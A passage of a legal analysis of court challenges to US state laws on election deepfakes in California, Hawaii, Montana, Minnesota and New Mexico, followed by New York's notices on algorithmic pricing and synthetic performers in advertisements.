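California accepted that AB 2839's restrictions had to survive strict scrutiny. Mendez found the law content-based because it applied only to deceptive speech about candidates, officials and voting. He also found viewpoint discrimination, since the law banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not those that flattered one. The law also favoured candidates and broadcasters, who could post deceptive media with a disclaimer, over ordinary users with a serious message, who could not.

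The finding of viewpoint discrimination is debatable. Defamation law also allows suits only over damaging falsehoods, not flattering ones, and AB 2839 protected candidates of every party. But AB 2839 went well beyond defamation. It also protected confidence in election results, so it banned a fake video of an official stuffing ballots but not one of the same official guarding them.

This finding helped the plaintiffs answer California's argument that AB 2839 could survive the comparison of valid and invalid uses that *Moody* requires. Mendez relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks without weighing its valid uses, because the ban favoured some ideas over others. He acknowledged that AB 2839 had some valid uses, against defamatory or fraudulent deepfakes, but thought the invalid ones would outweigh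 them anyway. A state that regulated both flattering and damaging deepfakes would have a stronger argument that courts must make the full comparison.

### Defamation, fraud and impersonation

California also compared the deepfakes it had banned to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez found that AB 2839 omitted the elements that keep those categories narrow. It punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to something as indefinite as a candidate's electoral prospects. Unlike fraud law, it did not require a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The state answered that lies meant to manipulate voters cause legally recognised harm, but Mendez replied that an intent to deceive was not enough, because *Alvarez* had protected even a deliberate lie.

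The judge thought AB 2839 departed most from tradition in who it allowed to sue. A defamation plaintiff must be the person whose reputation suffered, but under AB 2839 almost anyone who saw a video could sue its maker, which invited malicious suits from political opponents.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group supporting California, offered a closer comparison to laws against impersonating government officials and misappropriating a person's image. A deepfake resembles the conduct those laws prohibit because it uses a real person's face and voice to make a false statement believable, whereas Xavier Alvarez's lie used nobody's identity. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws. AB 2839 protected voting machines as well as people, and it let strangers enforce rights that usually belong to the person impersonated.

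### A compelling interest and a list of narrower laws

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited an early 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden and urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The state's expert testified that deepfakes can confuse voters, discourage them from voting and reduce their trust in results.

Another judge might have required stronger evidence of harm. Alliance Defending Freedom notes that the same expert, in evidence on AB 2655, described research on how political deepfakes affect viewers as "limited." The plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, cited studies that found small or statistically insignificant effects compared with those of false text. Mendez accepted evidence of a risk, although Justice Kennedy had required a direct causal link in *Alvarez*. This did not affect the result, because AB 2839 failed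 on the ground that less restrictive alternatives were available.

He named several measures that would restrict less speech:

- rely on existing suits for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement;
- punish only falsehoods that cause a legally recognised harm, such as actual interference with voters, coercion or intimidation;
- confine the law to demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote;
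- allow only candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed to sue;
- encourage fact-checking and counterspeech, pay for public education about AI, or set up committees on deceptive election content.

California's best reply came from its expert, who called political deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too quickly for governments to counteract. A defamation suit is little help to a candidate if the election is over before the court rules. John Ayers, an expert for the plaintiffs, answered that the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, were already correcting falsehoods at scale. Mendez found this persuasive and said California had no substantial evidence that such measures would fail.

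The disagreement between the experts looks like a question of fact, which courts usually leave for trial. Mendez settled it through the burden of proof, which strict scrutiny places on the state and which California could not meet by showing that a ban was easier. His reliance on Community Notes is the weaker part of his reasoning, because the system works only on X and the New Hampshire fake arrived by telephone. But the case for a narrower statute does not depend on either expert. A law against interfering with voters could cover a recording urging people not to vote, so California's clearest example of harm supports a much narrower law than AB 2839.

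### Vagueness

Mendez also held AB 2839 void for vagueness, because whether a video harms a candidate's electoral prospects depends on who watches it. His example was a satirical clip in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. The clip might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else, and the person posting it could not know which effect would be greater.

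California's uncertainty about the Harris video made this worse. Early in the case, the state said that a voter who saw the video could have believed it was real. It later argued that the plaintiffs' parodies did not purport to be authentic, so the law did not cover them. At the hearing in August 2025, its lawyer would not say whether the law applied to the video. Mendez reasoned that if the state could not classify the best-known example, ordinary people could not be expected to classify their own content.

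### The label on satire

California's most moderate argument was that satirists could publish whatever they liked if they added a one-sentence disclaimer. Mendez considered the disclaimer compelled speech. A cautious satirist would add it to avoid a lawsuit, because AI parody can look authentic even if it ultimately fools no one.

California asked the court to review the disclaimer requirement under exacting scrutiny, the test for campaign-finance disclosure. The government must show that the rule is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest and narrowly tailored, but not that it is the least restrictive means available. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but used a version of this test to uphold a requirement that certain broadcast political advertisements identify who was responsible for them. California's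 analogy was reasonable because its label would also have helped voters judge a political message without preventing anyone from speaking.

Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists work in a creative medium, where any compelled words interfere with the expression. Naming an advertisement's sponsor identifies the source of the message, while California's required label would have told viewers how to understand it. Mendez wrote that even if the comparison had been apt, transparency laws that compel speech still face strict scrutiny.

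Mendez relied most on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. The Supreme Court refused to treat compelled statements of fact more leniently than compelled opinions, or to use the commercial-speech test, because the required facts were bound up with a charitable appeal. It noted that the state could publish the figures itself. Mendez also cited *NIFLA* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*. *NIFLA* helps him less than the other two cases because the majority never needed to apply strict scrutiny to California's notices. *X Corp.*, which binds judges in California, is more direct because it applies strict scrutiny even to a pure transparency measure if the measure compels non-commercial speech.

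The label might also have failed the milder test, exacting scrutiny. Mendez described AB 2839 with a phrase from *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), in which the Fourth Circuit considered a Maryland law requiring news sites and other platforms to publish information about who bought political advertisements. That law was much closer to campaign finance regulation than California's label was, and the court held that it probably failed even exacting scrutiny.

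Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire "would kill the joke." He separately objected to the disclaimer's size, which he said would fill the whole screen in many videos, and cited the Ninth Circuit's decision against San Francisco's much smaller soft-drink warning. An undue burden invalidates a disclosure requirement even when the required words are true and uncontroversial, so the size objection would apply under any of the tests.

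Kohls had already labelled his video a parody in its title, so that line is less convincing as a description of this joke. His choice also shows that a satirist can warn viewers briefly and in his own words. But a title is easily lost when someone else copies or reposts a video, and California could fairly argue that its disclaimer would travel with the video because it is displayed in the video itself.

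### A smaller label on all deceptive media

California asked Mendez to keep the satire disclaimer and remove only the rule on type size. He refused because, with the rest of the law gone, it would require labels on satire but not on malicious fakes. The audio disclaimer he had left in place in 2024 failed for a similar reason, since it applied only to candidates depicting themselves. He faulted both provisions for singling out certain speakers instead of "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled."

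A legislature could read those words as an invitation to require a small label on every deceptive election video. The governor's office still wants a similar requirement. After the August 2025 hearing, The Washington Stand quoted a spokesperson defending "commonsense labeling requirements."

Such a law would resolve the objections about label size and singling out satire. If it also covered flattering fakes, it would avoid the viewpoint problem and the guesswork about who might lose votes. *Riley* also offers some support, because the Supreme Court said in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A short factual disclosure requirement can therefore be constitutional outside advertising.

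But the label would still compel political speech because of its content, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* would still require strict scrutiny. The state would have to prove that voluntary labels, corrections by other users and public education were inadequate. It would also need evidence that labels help viewers, which researchers have begun to test in experiments. Mendez's objection about spoiling jokes would also remain, because even a small label can spoil one.

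Exempting satire would remove that objection, but someone would have to decide what counts as satire. Alliance Defending Freedom recounts that the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before concluding that it had no basis in fact. The word "deceptive" is similarly hard to apply. X Corp. gives the example of a real clip of JD Vance saying that Democrats call Republicans anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits." The clip stops just before he adds that this does not apply to him or Donald Trump, which arguably changes his meaning. Requiring a "made with AI" label would avoid the need to judge what is deceptive, but it would miss the Vance clip and cover much harmless material.

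### Who the order protects

Mendez barred the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs: Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* overstates the order's scope by saying it permanently blocks the state from enforcing the law. The narrow relief fits *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need.

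Another satirist could cite the ruling in defence, and a court would probably give it weight. But one federal trial judge's decision does not bind California's state courts, and private citizens who might sue under AB 2839 were not parties to the case. California did not appeal this ruling, so no higher court has reviewed its reasoning on labels.

### The platform law and the appeal

Mendez had already ruled on AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025. He held that the law treated X and Rumble as the publishers of their users' posts, which Section 230 forbids. Removing posts is something publishers do, and adding a label resembles editing because it changes how a post appears. The reporting system existed to support those two duties. He found that it also conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

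Legislators had expected this challenge. The first version of the bill included a sentence disclaiming any effect on Section 230, but they soon deleted it. A state senate committee later predicted a lawsuit over Section 230.

If the ruling stands, a state cannot make a platform label its users' deepfakes, even if the label is short, neutral and accurate. Mendez did not rule on the First Amendment claims against AB 2655 because he decided the case on the federal statute.

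His judgment of 20 August 2025 protects only X and Rumble. California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers. That agreement ends if the appeals court vacates the judgment.

California appealed the AB 2655 judgment to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025, in case No. 25-6138, and filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026. Its opponents quote it as arguing that AB 2655 gives platforms no choice about what to remove and so does not regulate their editorial choices. This argument is too broad, because a state could use it to defend any order to delete posts. X Corp. adds that platforms would still have to decide which videos met the definition. California also argues that platforms need only respond to reports. The Ninth Circuit's past decisions give this argument more support, because several stress the burden of monitoring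 users' posts. But those decisions also treat removal itself as publishing, and AB 2655 required platforms to identify and remove copies of fakes they had already taken down.

The state also warns that a broad reading of Section 230 would weaken laws against other harmful material, including images of child sexual abuse. Its opponents disagree with each other about this. Alliance Defending Freedom points out that the Ninth Circuit has let some claims over such images proceed. FIRE and TechFreedom, which support the platforms, accept in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) that Section 230 overrides state laws on such images when a state applies those laws to platforms for hosting users' posts.

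The plaintiffs filed their answers on 11 March 2026. Alliance Defending Freedom asked the Ninth Circuit to strike down AB 2655 under the First Amendment as well, noting that California had conceded in the trial court that strict scrutiny applied to this law too. The judges could rule for the platforms on Section 230 alone, without deciding the First Amendment question. If they reject the Section 230 defence, they could decide the constitutional claims themselves or return them to Mendez. As of August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page listed neither an oral argument nor a decision.

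## Election deepfake laws in Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

The election deepfake laws in Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota each differed from California's. Hawaii regulated only "advertisements" and let people publish deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. Montana covered only people working in elections and exempted satire. Minnesota made sharing an election deepfake a crime, even with a disclaimer. Federal judges have blocked Hawaii's law and, for two plaintiffs, Montana's. Minnesota's ban remains in force because no court has decided whether it is constitutional.

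### Hawaii's disclaimer for deceptive advertisements

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, barred people from distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people voted. The ban applied in every even-numbered year from the first working day of February until the general election, about nine months. The definition, set out in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026), covered advertisements made with AI or other digital technology that showed someone saying or doing something that never happened, in a way that a reasonable viewer would believe.

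A disclaimer removed all liability. It had to tell viewers that someone had manipulated the media by technical means and that the events shown did not occur. On a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. On an audio recording, it had to be spoken at the beginning and end. Anyone who had edited existing material also had to cite the original.

The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1,000 and 30 days in jail for a first offence, and $2,000 and a year in jail for a second. A violation intended to cause violence was a felony. The people depicted and any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived could sue for damages.

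The Babylon Bee, which also sued California, challenged Hawaii's law in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics and religion to some 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels," but planned not to because she would not add a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for both plaintiffs on 30 January 2026, three days before the restrictions were due to resume.

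### What counted as an advertisement

Regulations of commercial speech face an easier test, but Hawaii's law on advertisements mostly covered political speech with nothing for sale. The state's election code defined an advertisement as any communication, apart from "sundry items such as bumper stickers," that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side. The communication could identify a candidate merely "by implication."

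Hawaii asked Park to read the definition as covering only plain appeals to vote for or against someone. She refused because the Ninth Circuit had found the definition precise enough without such a limit. The state's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the Act applied to a private message seen by one person.

The state then argued that the Act did not apply to The Babylon Bee, since no reasonable reader would believe satire. Park pointed out that readers had mistaken the site's articles for real news and that fact-checkers had examined them. The Act had no exemption for satire, and O'Brien's images looked remarkably like the governor. Hawaii had also never promised not to prosecute either plaintiff, which helped them establish standing, the right to bring the case.

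Park applied strict scrutiny because Hawaii admitted that the Act regulated speech by subject matter. The disclaimer option did not lower that standard, because *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which applies strict scrutiny to compelled non-commercial speech, binds federal judges in Hawaii too. A satirist who refused to use the disclaimer had to stay silent or risk prosecution. Park agreed with the California ruling that such a disclaimer ruins a joke. She objected to the compelled message itself, so smaller lettering would not have led to a less strict test.

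### Fakes that help a candidate

Hawaii avoided one of California's mistakes by also covering fakes that helped a candidate, since those can change how people vote. Park accepted that the Act did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face, but she still expected enforcement to be one-sided, because a candidate is unlikely to sue over a fake that wins them votes.

That prediction is sensible, but the same reasoning would count against almost any law that lets injured people sue, including defamation law. It also has little bearing on prosecutors, who could act against a flattering fake. Park did not need it for the result. The Act discriminated by content, and also by speaker, because it treated broadcasters and online services more leniently than ordinary users, and this was enough to require strict scrutiny.

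The broader coverage did affect her method. When a law discriminates by viewpoint, courts can skip the comparison of valid and invalid uses that *Moody* requires. Park was unsure whether they can skip it for a law that discriminates only by content and speaker, so she made the comparison as a precaution. Hawaii still lost because the Act, though it had valid uses against defamation and fraud, also covered satire, commentary and anything that "digital technology" had altered. The Act did not define that phrase, which could include the slightest edit to a photograph.

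### The experts on counter-speech and voter education

Park agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in the integrity of its elections. She relied on the state's experts, who cited research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters, reduce trust in news and discourage people from voting. She found no explicit support in the studies before her for the legislature's claim that deepfakes lead to electoral violence. The case therefore depended on whether Hawaii could protect its elections in a way that restricted less speech.

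The experts disagreed about counter-speech, the correction of false claims with true ones. Hawaii's expert, like California's, said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to work. Lucas, testifying for the plaintiffs, replied that the same is true of written misinformation. He added that crowd-sourced fact-checking can identify falsehoods at scale and reduces their spread. Park called counter-speech a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence."

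This is the least satisfying part of the opinion. Park decided the case without a trial, at a stage when, as she herself wrote, a judge does not weigh evidence. Lucas's comparison with written falsehoods also does not show that a correction arrives in time. The fact-checking studies are more relevant, but crowd-sourced corrections do not reach texts and emails, which the Act also covered. Park could still rule against Hawaii because the state had the burden of proof, as in California.

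The experts were much closer on voter education. Lucas said that it would probably reduce the harm more effectively than a ban. Hawaii's expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to recognise political deepfakes and less likely to believe them. His only apparent reservation was that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban. Park answered that, under *NIFLA*, a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency."

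Agreeing that education helps does not mean agreeing that it works as well as a ban, particularly a few weeks before an election. But Hawaii did little more than assert that education would be less effective, and the legislative history did not show that lawmakers had considered any alternative.

Hawaii also had older laws it could use. Its election-fraud statute already punished people who knowingly published false information about the time, date, place or means of voting. In defending the Act against the facial challenge, the state had also said that much of the speech the Act restricted was defamation anyway. This weakened its argument that the Act was necessary, because people could already sue over that speech, and Hawaii submitted no evidence that the older laws were inadequate.

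### A mental state that made the law less clear

A requirement of recklessness usually protects speakers, because it excuses honest mistakes. Hawaii argued that its requirement limited the Act's scope, but Park thought it made the law vague. A speaker had to estimate the risk that a post would damage a candidate's prospects or change votes, and officials would later make their own estimate, which their political preferences could influence.

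Her criticism is persuasive because most political messages are meant to change votes. Someone who posts an effective attack on a governor knows that it may reduce the governor's support, so requiring that the speaker disregard that risk excludes very little campaign speech. The law would have separated satirists from fraudsters more clearly if it had required that the speaker know the depiction is false and intend viewers to believe it, but it would still have faced strict scrutiny.

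Park permanently barred the attorney general, the members of the state's Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecutor from enforcing the Act. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, describes the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary, but the injunction's wording is not limited to satire or to the two plaintiffs. However, the voter organisations that the Act authorised to sue were not parties to the case.

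### Montana's law and the campaign mailers

The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) is narrower. It applies only to people and organisations "working in an official election capacity" that pay for or sponsor a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot, and only if they knew or should have known that it was a deepfake. The restriction covers the 60 days before voting begins.

As in Hawaii, a label makes the communication lawful, but Montana's label can be much smaller. It must be in 12-point bold type in print, fill 4% of the picture height in a video, or run for eight seconds in an audio recording. A first violation brings civil penalties. A second can lead to six months in jail and a $500 fine, and a third is a felony punishable by up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Candidates and parties can also sue, but they must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a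 higher standard than in most civil cases.

SB 25 exempts satire and parody. It also exempts online services for content that others provide, which avoids the conflict with Section 230 that defeated California's platform law.

The plaintiffs were Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, and Accountability in State Government, the political committee whose advertising he coordinates. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes the mailers that led to the dispute. Some used AI to show candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to symbolise legislation they had supported. Another showed a candidate dispensing ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump, to criticise support for a higher fuel tax. Candidates and their allies complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus.

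In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, Senator Janet Ellis, the law's main sponsor, said it "just requires disclosure" for such mailers. Bartel's lawyers said that the mailers were not fakes and that the state had no business arbitrating the truth.

The law lets campaigns send labelled mailers, as Ellis says, but the required wording is harder to defend than a plain notice that an image came from AI. The label must state that AI has significantly edited the item and that the speech or conduct shown "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful." On a mailer about a candidate's voting record, readers could take that as an admission that the criticism is false.

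SB 25 can also require a false label. Its definition of a deepfake includes realistic images altered with "other digital technology," but the only label wording it permits attributes the alteration to artificial intelligence. A committee that altered a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software would have to say that AI was used.

### Judge Watters's order

If the mailers were satire, the satire exemption should have settled the matter early. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute report in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* that Gallus conceded they were satire only on the eve of the injunction hearing on 21 August 2026. Three complaints had been pending for months by then. An exemption is of limited use to a campaign that doesn't learn it qualifies until after the primary election.

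The late concession did not end the case, and Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she found the fear of enforcement legitimate because of the complaints during the primary and Gallus's actions.

*Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), a column for the conservative site PJ Media, attributes the injunction to concerns about viewpoint discrimination. Those concerns likely stem from SB 25's definition of a deepfake, which covers a false depiction whose maker intends either to damage the reputation of a candidate or party or to "otherwise deceive a voter." A sponsor who invents a flattering scene therefore breaks the law only if they intend to deceive a voter, whereas intent to damage a candidate's reputation is enough by itself.

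Montana could answer that its law is more even-handed than California's AB 2839 because the second half covers flattering fakes. It could add that the word "otherwise" implies that injury to reputation is one form of deception. The preamble weakens this answer, because it justifies the law by citing "false, negative portrayals" of politicians and does not mention flattering ones.

MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports a finding that the law "likely" violates the First Amendment, which is the usual finding at this stage and does not settle the question. The order allowed Bartel and his committee to go ahead with their advertisements for the general election, but it did not excuse other Montana campaigns from the label.

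### Minnesota's criminal ban

Minnesota's 2023 statute makes it a crime to share a deepfake that depicts someone without their consent if the sharer knows, or has reason to know, that it is a deepfake and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. The depiction must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it."

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes first applied for 90 days before an election. In 2024 the legislature extended it to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the period after absentee voting starts. It also added an unusual penalty, under which state and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office and can never be appointed to another office.

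Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody at the centre of the California case, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged Minnesota's statute in September 2024. Franson had shared Elon Musk's repost of the video without saying that it was a parody. The district court denied their request for a preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed that decision on 9 February 2026 in an opinion by Chief Judge Colloton (*Kohls v. Ellison*, 2026).

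Kohls lost because he had labelled his Harris video a "parody" and included a notice that its sounds or visuals had been edited or generated. Colloton reasoned that viewers could not reasonably take a labelled parody as fact, so the video was not a deepfake under the statute and did not put Kohls at legal risk. Kohls said that he also posted unlabelled videos, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. He also had no evidence that the law had deterred people from sharing his work, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

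This reasoning gives labelled parody a protection that the statute does not mention. The protection can disappear when someone else shares the video without the label, as Franson did. She did have standing, because without the label a reasonable person might have believed the video, and there was evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting senator had thought it realistic. In Minnesota, a politician who reposts a video without its label is arguably committing a crime, even if the creator's labelled post is lawful.

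Franson, who had voted for the law, lost because she waited more than sixteen months after its enactment to ask for an injunction. She argued that the delay should be measured from the 2024 amendments, but Colloton replied that they changed only the timing and the penalties. She also relied on the rule that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is an irreparable injury. He answered that the Supreme Court still expects reasonable diligence from people who seek emergency relief.

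Colloton expressly left the constitutional question open, and Franson can still seek a permanent injunction despite her delay. Kohls can submit better evidence of standing. In a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, a federal court held in December 2025 that X Corp. also lacked standing. Minnesota has therefore kept its law, although no court has held that it satisfies the First Amendment.

Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state may keep enforcing its political deepfake ban while the case continues. Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal on 9 March 2026, the latest filing listed in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. The *xAI TRO Order* (2026) cites the trial court's ruling against Franson on the issue of delay in refusing xAI emergency relief from Minnesota's ban on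 nudification tools.

If a court reaches the merits, Minnesota will have some advantages over California. Its ban applies to anyone who intends to influence an election, even by flattering a candidate, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* does not bind judges in the Eighth Circuit. But the law is content-based, and a speaker who intends people to believe a deepfake has no way to publish it legally during the restricted periods. The state would have to show that a total ban was necessary when it could have required a label.

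### The New Mexico lawsuit

The Babylon Bee also sued members of New Mexico's ethics commission on 11 August 2026. The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law ‘spoils the joke’* (2026) explains that HB 182, a 2024 law, requires a prominent disclaimer on covered political advertisements that use AI to generate or manipulate images, video or audio. The Bee had already posted a mock tourism advertisement featuring an AI version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice who was on the November ballot. Its chief executive, Seth Dillon, said the site would publish jokes even if they were likely to break the law.

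That statement should help the Bee show standing, since the site refuses the kind of label that defeated Kohls's standing in Minnesota. But the Bee sued about two years after the law passed, so New Mexico could use the argument about delay to oppose any request for a preliminary injunction. A decision in New Mexico, which is in the Tenth Circuit, would be useful because the rulings against California, Hawaii and Montana all came from trial judges in the Ninth.

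### How the drafting choices affected the results

| Law | Conduct covered | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, Act 191 (2024) | Recklessly distributing a believable digital fake that takes a side on a candidate or ballot question | Makes the item lawful; must match the largest text | Permanent injunction, January 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 (2025) | Sponsoring a fake of a candidate or party to injure its reputation or deceive voters | Makes the item lawful; 4% of picture height on video | Preliminary injunction for Bartel and his committee, September 2026 |
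| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Sharing a realistic fake without consent to injure a candidate or influence an election | Not offered as a way to comply | In force; no ruling on the merits |
| New Mexico, HB 182 (2024) | Publishing covered political advertisements that use AI-made or AI-altered media | Required | Babylon Bee sued in August 2026 |

Hawaii and Montana exempted online services from their laws, which kept Section 230 out of both disputes. Hawaii's law also covered flattering deepfakes, which helped the state a little by avoiding a finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint on its face. Montana's law was open to that objection because its definition includes injury to reputation.

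Hawaii did not avoid an injunction by calling the regulated speech "advertisements" or by making the disclaimer optional. Montana's smaller label and satire exemption did not prevent one either, but Montana's injunction was preliminary, so it is weaker evidence of how a court would finally rule.

The drafting of Minnesota's law contributed little to its success in court. Hawaii's law also required that a reasonable person would believe the fake, and the Babylon Bee still had standing there because it does not label its jokes. A satirist who does not label jokes and who sued Minnesota promptly after a new restriction could probably obtain the ruling on the merits that Kohls and Franson did not get. The safest model in these cases may be Hawaii's older election-fraud statute, which is limited to knowing lies about matters such as how and when to vote. The plaintiffs did not challenge that statute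 and cited it as a reason the state did not need Act 191.

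## Labels on all AI content and on AI in commerce

The election deepfake laws regulated political speech, where the constitutional tests are hardest for a state to meet. Legislatures have also required AI labels in shops and advertisements, where the tests are easier to meet. California requires a hidden mark on images, video and audio from AI generators, whatever their subject. Of the labels courts have upheld, the closest to these is a notice about prices that New York requires.

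### New York's pricing notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in May 2025, covers businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set the price that customer sees. They must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" on or near the price. Personal data means any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The Act exempts insurers, some financial institutions and certain discounts for existing subscribers. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and she must send a letter demanding a correction before seeking up to $1,000 per violation.

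The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, and Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the case on 8 October. The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) reprints his opinion, which applies Zauderer review. Rakoff found the notice purely factual because a business has to post it only if it has set the price the way the notice describes. He also found it uncontroversial because nobody disputes that these retailers use algorithmic pricing, though people may argue about the practice, and because the notice concerns the retailers' dealings with their own customers. His reasoning is close to the distinction Justice Breyer drew in his *NIFLA* dissent between a disputed topic and a disputed fact.

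Rakoff did not require New York to show that retailers were deceiving anyone or to provide data on the harm. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had already applied *Zauderer* to menu calorie counts and to labels on products containing mercury, and Rakoff held that a state may inform shoppers about the terms on which they buy. As for the burden, the notice is one sentence in any legible font, and a web page has more room than a printed advertisement.

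The retailers say the notice is misleading even when it is true. If a shop's algorithm offers a discount to someone who left shoes in an online basket, they argue, the notice suggests that the shop has exploited private information, such as income or health, to raise the price. They also object to the notice's passive voice, which they say implies that machines set prices without people. Rakoff called their predictions about customers speculative and added that some customers may pay more even if algorithmic pricing lowers prices on average.

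The retailers had relied on the Ninth Circuit's glyphosate decision, which rejected a warning partly for its overall message. Rakoff read that decision as based on one misleading word, "known," in the phrase "known to cause cancer." That reading is narrow, since California's longer glyphosate warning also failed. A judge in the Ninth Circuit might give the retailers' argument more weight.

The retailers' better argument on appeal is that Rakoff dismissed the case too early. He ruled before either side could gather evidence, at a stage when a judge must accept the plaintiff's plausible factual allegations. A survey could show how shoppers understand the eleven-word sentence. If the Second Circuit agrees, it could revive the lawsuit without deciding that the notice is unconstitutional.

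The Act took effect on 10 November 2025, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. The retailers filed their appeal brief in January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, compares the notice to a cigarette warning in *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026). EPIC (2026), the privacy group that supported California's election law, filed a brief supporting New York. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

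A related ruling may help New York defend its pricing notice. On 5 August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats share customers' data with restaurants. Reuters' *US appeals court declares NYC law on sharing food delivery customers’ data* (2026) reports that the law failed because it compelled the companies to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. The pricing notice tells customers about the seller's own practice, so it is less vulnerable to that objection.

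### From notices to bans

Some legislatures have decided that a notice is not enough and have banned surveillance pricing. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 for a ban with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty programmes (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Seattle had passed a ban the month before, and New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had similar laws.

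A ban can be easier to defend than a label if it regulates only what a seller charges. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), a case about credit-card surcharges, the Supreme Court treated ordinary price controls as regulation of conduct and rules about how sellers communicate prices as regulation of speech. But a law aimed at pricing advice from software may be harder to defend. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni suspended part of a New York law that stopped landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of certain software. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generated them. The judge held that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, but called the question a "close call."

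The rulings by Rakoff and Caproni, who sit in the same courthouse, are compatible. New York's pricing notice received Zauderer review because it added information, while the rent law received a stricter test because it restricted a recommendation. A software company fighting a ban like the rent law could cite the pricing notice as a milder alternative the state had already adopted.

### Artificial actors in advertisements

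New York's second notice comes from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer," a digital figure meant to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real one. The duty applies to the business that produces or creates the advertisement, and only if it actually knows about the figure. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports that California has adopted a similar requirement with the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

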